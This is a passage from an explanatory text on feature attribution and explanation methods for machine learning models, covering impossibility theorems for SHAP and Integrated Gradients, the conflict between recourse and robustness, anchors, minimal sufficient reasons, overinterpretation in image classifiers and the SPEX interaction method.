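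The conditional average avoids unrealistic inputs but can give credit to features that the model ignores. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the population. Suppose also that both features have a population average of 0 and equal 1 in the input being explained. Knowing either feature is enough to predict the output, so each gets a SHAP value of 1/2, although the model never uses $x_2$. With the independence shortcut, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. The shortcut is therefore better for finding out what the model computes, while the conditional average is better for finding out which features carry information about its output.

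The uniqueness theorem cannot determine these choices, because it applies only once $v$ is fixed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace several known failures, including sensitivity to the baseline, to choices of this kind. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices, since an attribution is meaningful only relative to them.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

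Many people who use SHAP want to know what would happen if a feature changed. The sickness score shows why a Shapley value near zero does not, in general, mean that changing the feature would have no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that made this inference, concluding that rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved the much stronger result that, for a flexible class of models, a feature's attribution may provide no information at all about the effect of changing it.

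Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. For attributions $\Phi_j$ and a baseline distribution $\mu$, the completeness property of Integrated Gradients becomes

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, \mu, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, the attribution of feature $j$ must be the same as if $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough, but the plain gradient and LIME do not.

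The user wants to know how the output changes as one feature moves by up to $\delta$ in either direction while the others stay fixed. An applicant may ask whether a higher income would help (the recourse task), or a hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis (the spurious-feature task). In each case the user sees only the attribution and has to choose between two possible behaviours of the output, such as rising and falling.

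The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must include some values of the feature outside the range of interest. If the baseline is the training data, one such example is enough. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to contain, for any two behaviours near the input, models that behave that way there and follow other straight lines farther out. Large enough neural networks of rectified linear units meet this assumption because they can represent any piecewise linear function. Linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere.

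Call the two behaviours "rising" and "falling". The user's rule can be anything that turns an attribution into an answer, including a random one. Its specificity is the probability that it answers "rising" for a rising model, taking the worst case over all rising models. Its sensitivity is the same for "falling". Theorem 3.3 states that under the two assumptions, every rule satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

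Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "falling" with a fixed probability $\tau$ has a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1 - \tau$, which is the best the theorem allows. If a rule is right at least 90 percent of the time for every rising model, it cannot be guaranteed to be right more than 10 percent of the time for every falling model.

### The proof with one feature

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$. The attribution therefore contains no information about the slope at $x$, and changing $f$ far from $x$ can give it any value.

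For example, let the input be $x = 0$, let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1, and suppose the user cares about changes of up to 1/2. Take a model with slope $s$ near the input and slope $k$ to the right of 1/2:

$$f(t) = \begin{cases} -s/2 & \text{if } t < -1/2 \\ s\,t & \text{if } -1/2 \leq t \leq 1/2 \\ s/2 + k\,(t - 1/2) & \text{if } t > 1/2 \end{cases}$$

The terms involving $s$ cancel in the average, leaving $k/16$. Since $f(0) = 0$, the attribution is $-k/16$ regardless of the slope near the input.

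| Slope near the input ($s$) | Slope beyond 1/2 ($k$) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −8 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | −0.5 |

The first two models behave in opposite ways near the input but have the same attribution, while the first and the last behave identically near the input but have opposite attributions. If a rule outputs "falling" with probability $h$ for an attribution of 0.5, it is correct for the first model with probability $1 - h$ and for the second with probability $h$. Its specificity and sensitivity can therefore sum to at most 1, as the theorem states.

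For a model with many features, Bilodeau and colleagues use a sum of one-feature functions. Because the attribution method is linear, each feature's attribution reduces to the one-feature case. The same construction extends the theorem to groups of features. If the class of models is rich enough to treat ten pixels separately, for example, seeing all ten attributions does not help a user work out what happens when all ten pixels change.

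The theorem applies to SHAP when it is computed with the shortcut of treating features as independent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for SHAP with conditional averages, but proving it would require a different technique.

### Gradients and direct queries

The gradient depends only on the model's behavior near the input, so this construction does not affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can perfectly distinguish a nearly flat model from one that is not, if the changes of interest are small enough. How small they must be depends on the model, because for any fixed size of change, some smooth function is flat at the input and rises steeply just beyond it. The gradient therefore works only if one knows roughly how quickly the slope can vary. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) also proves impossibility results for gradient explanations.

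A more dependable approach is to change the feature and run the model again. To test whether a feature matters, one can draw $n$ random values of it within the range and check whether the output ever moves. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, then a bump of height $\varepsilon$ must have a certain width, and a random draw has a fair chance of landing on it. Bilodeau and colleagues give a specificity of 1 for this test and a sensitivity of

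$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a bump of 0.01, five draws are enough for a sensitivity of 92 percent. The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark and the same settings, the test needs roughly 20,000 runs to reach a sensitivity above 90 percent. That is a lot for one question, but it is possible, and the answer comes with a guarantee.

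### Eight datasets

A theorem about all models in a rich class might not matter for the networks that people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets. Five were tabular, covering wines, credit applications, chess endings, proteins and the age of abalone. The other three contained small images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset from different random starts and computed attributions for 20 test inputs per network.

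They found the true answers by moving each feature up and down by 10 percent of its range. In the recourse task, a rule predicted that increasing a feature would raise the output if its attribution was above a threshold. In the spurious-feature task, a rule predicted that the output was sensitive to a feature if the absolute value of its attribution was above a threshold. They varied the thresholds and plotted how often each rule was right.

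SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some tabular datasets but were also near chance on others. No method did much better than guessing on the images.

The recourse results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they appear. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times its difference from the average. If a feature is below average and has a positive coefficient, its SHAP value is negative, so the rule that treats the sign as the direction of the feature's effect wrongly predicts that increasing the feature would lower the output. On a linear model with symmetric data, this rule would be right about half the time, but dividing each SHAP value by the feature's difference from the average would give the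 correct answer every time. Integrated Gradients has the same problem when the baseline is the average, but not when it is each feature's minimum, because no feature can then be below its baseline. In the experiments, the minimum was generally the better baseline.

So SHAP probably fails partly because of how the rule uses its values. This use is common, however. Bilodeau and colleagues cite studies that use SHAP or Integrated Gradients to choose which features to adjust to make a model fairer. The theorem does not depend on this use, because it covers every rule, including one that divides by the distance.

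The image results also need some care because each feature was a single pixel, and a network's output barely depends on a 10 percent change in one pixel. People usually look at regions of a heatmap, which this experiment did not test. Its version of LIME fitted a linear model to copies of the input with a little random noise, which makes it more like a smoothed gradient than like the usual LIME for images, which masks superpixels. Its success on tabular data is therefore little evidence about how well the usual version works.

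### Two replies to the theorem

One objection to the theorem is that it concerns the worst case. Specificity and sensitivity, as defined here, require a rule to work for every model with a given behaviour, so a single pair of contrived models can make it fail. Bilodeau and colleagues respond that classical statistical tests use the same standard, and that infinitely many such pairs exist, all quite simple. They also prove a result about the average case. Take the models $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, an input of 1, and a baseline with mean 0 and mean square $m$ between 1/2 and 1. The slope at the input is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds 1/2. The attribution is $a(1-m) - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ exceeds $1/(1-m)$, which is always more than 2. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign for any $a$ between 1/2 and 2, a range that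 contains about 29 percent of draws.

A rule that is wrong 29 percent of the time is still better than a coin flip, so the average case is better than the worst one. In practice, the reliability of SHAP values depends on how closely training ties a network's behaviour near an input to its behaviour elsewhere. If the output rises steadily with income across the whole population, SHAP values, read correctly, will reflect that. The theorem shows that the attribution alone cannot establish that the output rises this way, so the user has to know it from another source.

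Another reply is that SHAP was never meant to answer what-if questions. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) says that SHAP explains a prediction relative to a background distribution, not a change from one input to another. In the one-feature example, the attribution of 0.5 is correct in this sense, because the output is 0.5 above average. This reply is sound, but anyone who makes it accepts most of what Bilodeau and colleagues wanted to establish. If SHAP does not answer what-if questions, an applicant should not use it to decide what to change, and an auditor should not use it to rule out a spurious cue. *VARSHAP* (2025) similarly warns that SHAP values may reflect average effects, which could mislead doctors about patients who respond differently from the general population.

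Later experiments also suggest that the difficulty extends beyond contrived models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features inside a language model and found that the SHAP rankings disagreed with the measured effects of editing those features. SHAP values for individual inputs predicted the direction of an effect better than values averaged over many inputs. They also seemed to predict its size better, but this advantage disappeared when the analysis controlled for which features were active.

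### Useful advice cannot always vary smoothly

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover methods such as LIME and the gradient. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove a different limit that applies to every method that gives each feature one number.

Fokkema and colleagues consider two requirements for attribution methods. The first, recourse sensitivity, treats the attributions as a direction in which to change the input. If a person can reach their goal by changing the input by at most a distance $\delta$, the attributions must point in a direction that gets them there. The second, robustness, requires that a small change in the input not make the attributions jump, so that similar people get similar advice. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for any reasonable definition of the person's goal,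 there is a continuous model for which no attribution method satisfies both requirements.

The function $f(x) = x^2$ shows the conflict. Suppose a person can move by up to 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 1. Only moving left works for people below −0.75, and only moving right works for people above 0.75, so the attribution must be negative for the first group and positive for the second. If it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point could reach the goal by moving either way, but an attribution of zero doesn't give them a direction. SmoothGrad, for example, gives $2x$, which is zero for someone at 0.

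This example resembles a real problem. One of the three, van Erven, had repeatedly failed to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card and could not find out why. In the paper's version, a program accepts a portrait only if the brightness of the person differs enough from that of the background. It computes the squared difference between the two averages, so it behaves like $x^2$. For one rejected portrait, each method gave every pixel the same value: zero for the gradient methods, a tiny negative number for SHAP, and a large positive number for LIME, which used the person and the background as its two regions. Following any of these explanations would leave the contrast unchanged. Making the background either lighter or darker would have worked, but an explanation with one number per pixel can indicate only one of these changes, and these explanations indicated neither.

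Fokkema and colleagues think that recourse should take priority over robustness when the aim is to help someone change a decision. A counterfactual explanation, which gives the nearest input that would reach the goal, always provides recourse, but it jumps wherever two such inputs are equally near. Such points are rare, but many people may be close to one. If the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the nearest one is always unique, and recourse and robustness no longer conflict. Few deep networks would satisfy this condition. A more promising option is to give people all the directions that work, such as "lighter or darker", instead of a single list of weights.

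The conflict between recourse and robustness affects every attribution method, but only for inputs near a point where the best advice changes. The other impossibility result, from Bilodeau and colleagues, can apply to any input, though it covers only complete and linear methods.

### Correlated features and retrained models

Both of these theorems concern the explanation of a single model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens to a ranking of features when one trains the same kind of model again. Suppose two features are so strongly correlated that a model can use either one. Training from one random start may produce a model that relies mostly on the first feature, while training from another may produce one that relies mostly on the second.

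Caraker and colleagues ask for a feature ranking that is faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking follows the size of the attributions in each model, a stable ranking is the same for all the models, and a complete ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other. "Complete" here has nothing to do with attributions adding up. The theorem states that no ranking has all three properties if one model gives feature A a larger attribution than feature B and another model gives B the larger one. A complete ranking must put either A or B above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it contradicts the attributions of one of them. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

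The result is nearly true by definition, so its importance depends on how often such pairs of models occur. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on breast tumour data. Two measurements, the largest perimeter and the largest area, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order by average SHAP value flipped in 48 percent of comparisons. Neural networks were less stable overall. Across 20 networks, 87 percent of feature pairs had flip rates above 10 percent, compared with 37 percent for the trees. Kernel SHAP's random sampling explains only a little of this instability, since repeated runs on a single network produced flip rates above 10 percent for 11 percent of pairs.

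In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent had at least one pair of correlated features whose order of importance flipped in more than 10 percent of retrained tree models. For the order to be unstable, the two features must be similarly important as well as correlated. In a set of real loan data, the applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and the order stayed stable.

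This instability could matter a great deal for individual decisions. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and looked at the top reason SHAP gave for each rejected loan. For 43 percent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason depended on the model.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the SHAP values over many retrained models and reporting a tie when two features cannot be separated. Averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate below 1 percent on artificial data, but for the two tumour measurements it was still 30 percent. The average also describes what such models tend to rely on, whereas an applicant rejected by a specific model may reasonably want to know what that model relied on. Caraker and colleagues stress that they are not criticising SHAP, which correctly computes the Shapley values of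 each model. For a single fixed network, the ranking can be faithful and complete, but it may change when the network is retrained.

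## Small groups of features that are enough for the decision

LIME and Shapley values give every feature a number. Other methods pick out a small group of features whose values are meant to be enough to keep the decision the same. No weighted sum could describe the earlier detector that needs all five of its parts, but a group made up of those five parts can.

### Three strengths of the claim

The strength of the claim that a small group of features is enough for the decision depends on how the other features may vary. Let $x$ be the input, $S$ the group and $c(x)$ the class the model assigns to $x$.

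A sufficient input subset is a group of features $S$ that keeps the model confident when all other features are masked. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) requires $f(x_S) \geq \tau$, where $x_S$ is the input with every feature outside $S$ replaced by its average, $f$ is the probability of the class, and $\tau$ is a chosen threshold such as 0.99. This condition concerns the model's output on a single altered input, $x_S$.

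An anchor is a rule under which the decision almost always stays the same while the other features vary at random. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, draw altered inputs $z$ from a distribution $D$ and require

$$P_{z \sim D}\big(c(z) = c(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big) \geq 0.95$$

The left-hand side is the rule's precision. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the words "not" and "bad", which together nearly guarantee a positive classification whatever the other words are.

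*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) defines a minimal sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, as a set of features $S$ that meets two conditions. Every possible input $z$ with $z_S = x_S$ must get the same decision as $x$, so that $c(z) = c(x)$, and this must no longer hold if any feature is removed from $S$.

A minimal sufficient reason has a precision of 1 under any distribution. An anchor guarantees less, because it can have exceptions that are rare in $D$ but common in practice. A sufficient input subset guarantees even less, because the network's decision may stay the same when the rest of a photograph is grey but change when the rest shows another object.

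### Searching for the group

To find a sufficient input subset, Carter and colleagues repeatedly mask the feature whose loss leaves the model's confidence highest, until every feature is masked. They then restore features in reverse order until the confidence reaches a set threshold. Masking any one feature in the resulting group would bring the confidence back below the threshold, although a smaller sufficient group may exist. They can also mask the whole group and search for another. In one beer review, three separate sets of words were each enough for a positive prediction about the aroma.

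With $p$ pixels, this takes about $p^2/2$ runs of the network, or half a million for a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels. For the larger images that Inception v3 uses, it would take about four billion. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) therefore rank the pixels by gradient and mask 100 at a time, which takes one or two minutes for 32 images. The groups are still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

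The search for an anchor starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. It estimates precision from random samples and draws more samples for rules whose precision it cannot yet distinguish. Among the rules that reach a precision of 0.95, Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the one with the highest coverage, meaning it applies to the most inputs. The default implementation for text looks for the shortest rule instead, because coverage can take a lot of computation, as *A Sea of Words* (2022) explains. Each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes, and *MAnchors* (2025) aims to save time by reusing earlier rules.

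Rules with high precision often apply to few cases. On three tabular datasets, anchors were right for 93 to 99.7 percent of the test cases they applied to, but on average each applied to only 1 to 29 percent of cases. One person's predicted income was so close to the decision boundary that the anchor had to include nine of the twelve features.

For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the superpixels in the rule and paste another image over the rest, so an anchor's precision is a probability over these composite images. Inception still classified the image as a beagle, with over 90 percent confidence, when parts of the dog appeared underwater or on a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues call this distribution "quite unrealistic", and *GANchors* (2019) objects that such images do not represent what the model was trained for.

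Sampling cannot establish a minimal sufficient reason, but proofs can. One can start with all the features fixed and free them one by one, keeping a feature free if a proof shows that the decision still cannot change. This takes only $p$ proofs, because adding features to a sufficient group never makes it insufficient. But each proof has to cover every possible input. Marques-Silva and Huang use truth tables for small examples, and a table for 1,024 black-or-white pixels would have $2^{1024}$ rows. Automated reasoning software can avoid listing them all, but Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that the reasoning's complexity is a drawback.

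A minimal sufficient reason might not be useful for a deep image network, even with unlimited computing power to find it. It has to include at least one feature from every set of features whose values could change the decision. Changing a few well-chosen pixels can often change an image network's decision, so the reason for a photograph's class would probably cover much of the photograph.

### Overinterpretation

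Carter and colleagues searched for sufficient input subsets in standard image classifiers and found that few pixels were often enough. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, three networks stayed 99 percent confident with an average of 22 to 26 of the 1,024 pixels. On ImageNet, Inception v3 stayed 90 percent confident with an average of 9 percent of the pixels, ranging from 1 percent for bearskins to 40 percent for English foxhounds. Many of these pixels were outside the object. They were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table for a pizza, and in the sky for a traffic light.

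Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a model finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They showed four people 100 CIFAR-10 photographs with only 5 percent of the pixels visible. The participants named the right class for 19 percent of them on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. They got 40 percent right with 30 percent of the pixels and 68 percent with half. ResNet18 classified 94.8 percent of test photographs correctly with 5 percent of the pixels, and 95.2 percent with whole photographs.

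This comparison is not quite fair to people, because the search picked the pixels to keep that network confident. Another ResNet18, trained from a different random start, got only 25.8 percent right with the same pixels.

Carter and colleagues tested whether the pixels contain a real signal by training new networks only on 5 percent subsets and testing them on 5 percent subsets of other photographs. The table gives the percentage the networks classified correctly.

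| Training and test images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Pixels chosen using a ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Pixels chosen using a ResNet18 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| Pixels chosen using a VGG16 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Random pixels | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the chosen pixels are valid statistical signals in the dataset, whichever network one uses to find them. But the table suggests another explanation for at least part of the result. Accuracy depends more on which network helped to choose the pixels than on which network learned from them. ResNet20 did better with 5 percent of the pixels, chosen using ResNet18, than with whole photographs. This is hard to explain unless the choice of pixels reveals what ResNet18 predicted from the whole photograph, since the search kept the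 pixels that best supported that prediction.

Random pixels cannot reveal the answer in this way, yet the new networks still classified about half the photographs correctly from them. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on a random tenth of the pixels ranked the right class first for 64.5 percent of images, compared with 71.4 percent for chosen pixels and 77.2 percent for whole photographs. Scattered pixels therefore contain a lot of information. But a random tenth of an ImageNet photograph has about as many pixels as a 95 by 95 thumbnail, so the network is not necessarily relying on a spurious cue.

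The new networks did not generalise to ordinary photographs. Those trained on chosen pixels, without the usual random crops and flips, classified only 21 to 42 percent of whole CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Carter and colleagues note that whole photographs are very different from anything these networks saw in training.

### The model's logic or its reaction to strange images

The original finding is hard to interpret because its training and test images differed in the opposite direction. The networks had trained on whole photographs, but the search tested them on images that were 95 percent blank. It tried about half a million masked versions of each CIFAR-10 photograph and kept whatever left the network most confident, so it was well suited to finding images that the network handles oddly. On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the 5 percent subsets than about the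 original photographs.

The chosen pixels also depend on the search. The gradient-based search mostly picked pixels near the edges of CIFAR-10 photographs, while the original search did not. For ResNet20, the original search picked many pixels along the bottom border, but this pattern came from the way it broke ties and disappeared when Carter and colleagues broke ties at random. If several different groups are each enough for the decision, finding one does not show that the network relied on it.

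There is some evidence that the small groups reflect how the networks classify ordinary images. Misclassified photographs had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, although the networks were less confident about them, which would normally mean that more pixels were needed. Randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels during training and testing made the subsets larger and raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted photographs from 75 to 80 percent. Carter and colleagues suggest that the deletions disrupt spurious signals. But training with deleted pixels also makes masked images more similar to the training data, which could also explain the larger subsets.

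The experiments show that these networks can be very confident about images that people cannot recognise. This is a weakness, but it does not show that the networks, when given a whole photograph, ignore the rest of it.

### An irrelevant feature with the largest Shapley value

Marques-Silva and Huang use minimal sufficient reasons to criticise Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features can be added. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason for the decision, and show that an irrelevant feature can have the largest Shapley value.

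Their example has four on-off features, which can be pictured as an alarm's mute switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds only if it is unmuted and exactly one sensor is active. Suppose it is unmuted and silent, with no sensor active. The three inactive sensors guarantee silence whether or not the alarm is muted, but if any one of them were free to change, it could set off the alarm. The three sensors are therefore the only minimal sufficient reason, and the mute switch is irrelevant.

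The Shapley value of the switch is computed by treating all settings of the unknown features as equally likely. The table shows how much learning that the alarm is unmuted raises the chance that it sounds.

| Sensors known to be inactive | Chance with the switch unknown | Chance when unmuted | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
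| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, the switch is equally likely to come after none, one, two or three of the sensors, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, 11/64, or about 0.17. The four values must sum to −3/16, the difference between the actual output of 0 and the average output. That leaves about −0.12 for each sensor, so the irrelevant switch has the largest absolute value.

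Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on-off features. In 62 percent of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. This happens in 10 percent of all function-input pairs, and an irrelevant feature comes first, as in the alarm, in only 0.16 percent. These functions may not resemble trained models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one with any number of on-off features.

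*Explainability is Not a Game*, the published version of the first paper, gives an example in which the decisive feature has a Shapley value of zero. A model predicts how many extra-curricular activities a student takes up. It predicts one for every honours student and other numbers for everyone else. For an honours student from a city who studies science, honours status alone determines the prediction, but its Shapley value is zero, while city and science have nonzero values. If the predictions for arts students without honours change from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, honours status becomes the most important feature by Shapley value, although the predictions for honours students stay the same.

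### Repairs and a reply

Marques-Silva and Huang blame the definition's averaging over all subsets of known features and its use of class labels as numbers. To fix this, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proposes listing all the minimal sufficient reasons for a prediction and seeing which features occur in them. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey make a related proposal, to score each feature by the share of minimal sufficient reasons that contain it. In the alarm example, each sensor would score 1 and the switch 0. Both proposals require finding all the minimal sufficient reasons, which is harder than finding one.

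One could also keep Shapley's rule and change the payoff. If the payoff is the probability that the predicted class stays the same, honours status gets all the credit in the student example. That payoff does not help with the alarm, whose output is already yes or no. If the payoff is instead 1 when the known features are enough for the decision and 0 otherwise, each sensor gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0. But computing this payoff requires the same computationally demanding proofs as before.

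Some critics reply that relevance and contribution are different notions. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, answer that they cannot see how to interpret a Shapley value of zero for a decisive feature without misleading people. They also quote an earlier justification of Shapley values, according to which any feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

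The critics are right about the mathematics. While any sensor's reading is still unknown, learning that the alarm is unmuted makes it twice as likely to sound, and the switch's positive value reflects this. The switch influences the model's output for other inputs, but not for this one. But a user would be wrong to take the feature with the largest value as the main reason for the silence, which is a natural way to read a list of importance scores. Relevance also has weaknesses. It is only a yes or a no, and it depends on every possible input, however unrealistic, so nearly every pixel might be relevant in an image network.

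### Setting the fidelity in advance

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, let the user choose how often an explanation should preserve the model's decision. Their method works with any technique that assigns attributions to pixels. For each image in a calibration set, they find the highest attribution threshold at which the model still predicts the same class when all pixels below the threshold are set to a fixed baseline. For a target of 95 percent, they choose a common threshold that is no higher than the individual thresholds of about 95 percent of these images. The explanation of a new image is all the pixels whose attributions reach the common threshold.

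This applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives guarantees about new cases from the same source as the old ones. Under the theorem, a new image has at most a 5 percent chance of needing a lower threshold than the common one. This does not quite guarantee that the class is preserved in 95 percent of cases, because a lower threshold adds pixels, and with a fixed baseline, added pixels can change the class back. This may be why the measured fidelity sometimes missed the target. At the 95 percent setting, fidelity was between 90 and 100 percent on five of the six datasets when the method selected whole superpixels, but as low as 73 percent when it selected single pixels.

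The table shows results for Imagenette, a small ten-class version of ImageNet. They are based on superpixels, with attributions from FastSHAP, a network trained to estimate Shapley values quickly.

| Target | Average share of the image kept | Measured fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 45% | 98.9% |
| 95% | 34% | 96.5% |
| 90% | 25% | 93.4% |
| 85% | 20% | 91.0% |

An explanation can also reach the target by keeping nearly the whole image, but it then explains very little. With Kernel SHAP attributions, the 95 percent setting kept 95 percent of the image on average. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers, even FastSHAP attributions required 90 percent of the image.

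Alkhatib and Lowry describe their explanations as sufficient regardless of the information in the excluded features, but they test only one baseline. Their claim is therefore closer to a claim about a sufficient input subset than one about a minimal sufficient reason. The target is also an average over many images. For a single image, one can run the network once on the masked version to check whether the class stays the same.

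## Explanations that count features in combination

A small group of features may be enough for a decision, but identifying the group does not show how much of the score comes from the features acting together. LIME and SHAP do not show this either, because single-feature methods divide joint effects among the individual features, as Deng and colleagues describe. An alternative is to give each combination of features its own weight.

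### One term for every subset

The two-patch score $2A + B + 4AB$ already has this form, with weights of 2 for A, 1 for B and 4 for the pair. Any function of $n$ features that are either present or absent can be written the same way. If $S$ is the set of features present, then

$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T)$$

We compute the terms starting with the smallest subsets. $I(\emptyset)$ is the output with no features present, and each later term is the output with only that subset present, minus the terms of all the smaller subsets it contains. For the two patches, the pair's term is 4, the interaction from the earlier example. Every subset adds one equation and one unknown, so there is always exactly one solution. We call these AND terms because each one counts only when all its features are present. The detector that needs all five of its parts, which LIME's five weights describe poorly,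 has only one nonzero AND term, equal to 1.

The drawback is the number of terms, one for each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ features. For 100 words that is about $10^{30}$ terms, and even a limit of five words per subset leaves about 79 million. If all the terms mattered, the expansion would be as long as a table of the model's output for every subset, and finding it would take $2^n$ runs of the model. The method is practical only if few terms are large (sparsity) and the large ones involve few features (low degree).

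Interaction indices, an older approach, set a maximum group size and assign a number to every group up to that size. They differ in how they treat interactions among larger groups. For a detector that needs three parts, with pairs as the largest groups allowed, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/3 and each single part 0. Faith-Banzhaf, which fits the outputs best when all masks count equally, gives each pair 1/2 and each single part −1/4. The disagreement between Shapley values and LIME therefore also occurs with pairs. Computing these indices also involves every group up to the maximum size, and the usual software can handle only about 20 features.

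### How SPEX finds the large terms

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, extended this approach to inputs of more than 1,000 words. They search for the terms of a different expansion, the Fourier transform for on-off features:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S)$$

A Fourier term is added when an even number of its features are present and subtracted when the number is odd. The table gives both expansions of the two-patch score.

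| Subset | AND term | Fourier term |
|---|---|---|
| Neither patch | 0 | 2.5 |
| A | 2 | −2 |
| B | 1 | −1.5 |
| A and B | 4 | 1 |

Both columns reproduce all four outputs, and one can convert either into the other. Multiplying the Fourier terms for A and B by −2 gives 4 and 3, the weights that LIME finds with a very wide kernel. Unlike the AND form, the Fourier form does not amplify noise. An AND term for five features adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so errors of 0.1 in each could add up to 3.2. A Fourier term is an average of outputs with plus or minus signs, so the same errors can change it by at most 0.1.

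SPEX first runs the model on 256 masks built from a random pattern. The pattern sorts all $2^n$ terms of the full expansion into 256 bins, and a Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives only the total in each bin. If few terms are large, many bins contain just one large term, and the total in each of those bins is close to that term.

To find which words the term belongs to, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with a chosen set of switches flipped in every mask. This reverses the sign of a term if its group contains an odd number of the flipped words. For example, flipping "never" but not "fails" reverses the sign of the term for that pair, while flipping both leaves it unchanged. After enough flips, the sequence of signs identifies the group. SPEX chooses the flips using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, so it can tolerate some wrong signs caused by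 small terms in the same bin.

SPEX does all this with three different random patterns. When it identifies a term, it subtracts the term from its bin in each pattern, which may leave another large term alone in one of those bins. It repeats this until it finds no new terms.

For an input of 93 to 215 words, SPEX runs the model 31,488 times (3 patterns × 256 masks × 41 versions, one unflipped and 40 flipped). The number grows slowly with length, reaching 43,008 runs for 974 to 1,992 words. For 8 to 11 words, SPEX uses 16,128 runs, which is more than trying every mask would take, since 11 words have only 2,048 possible masks.

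### Fidelity and examples

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. A small language model, DistilBERT, classified film reviews as positive or negative. Llama 3.2 3B answered questions about a paragraph (DROP) and questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA). For the questions, the methods explained how likely the model was to produce its original answer. The table gives the average $R^2$ on 10,000 random masks per input. Faith-Banzhaf is limited to pairs here and was too slow for the longer inputs.

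| Task and input length | SPEX | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf, pairs | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | – | −0.23 |
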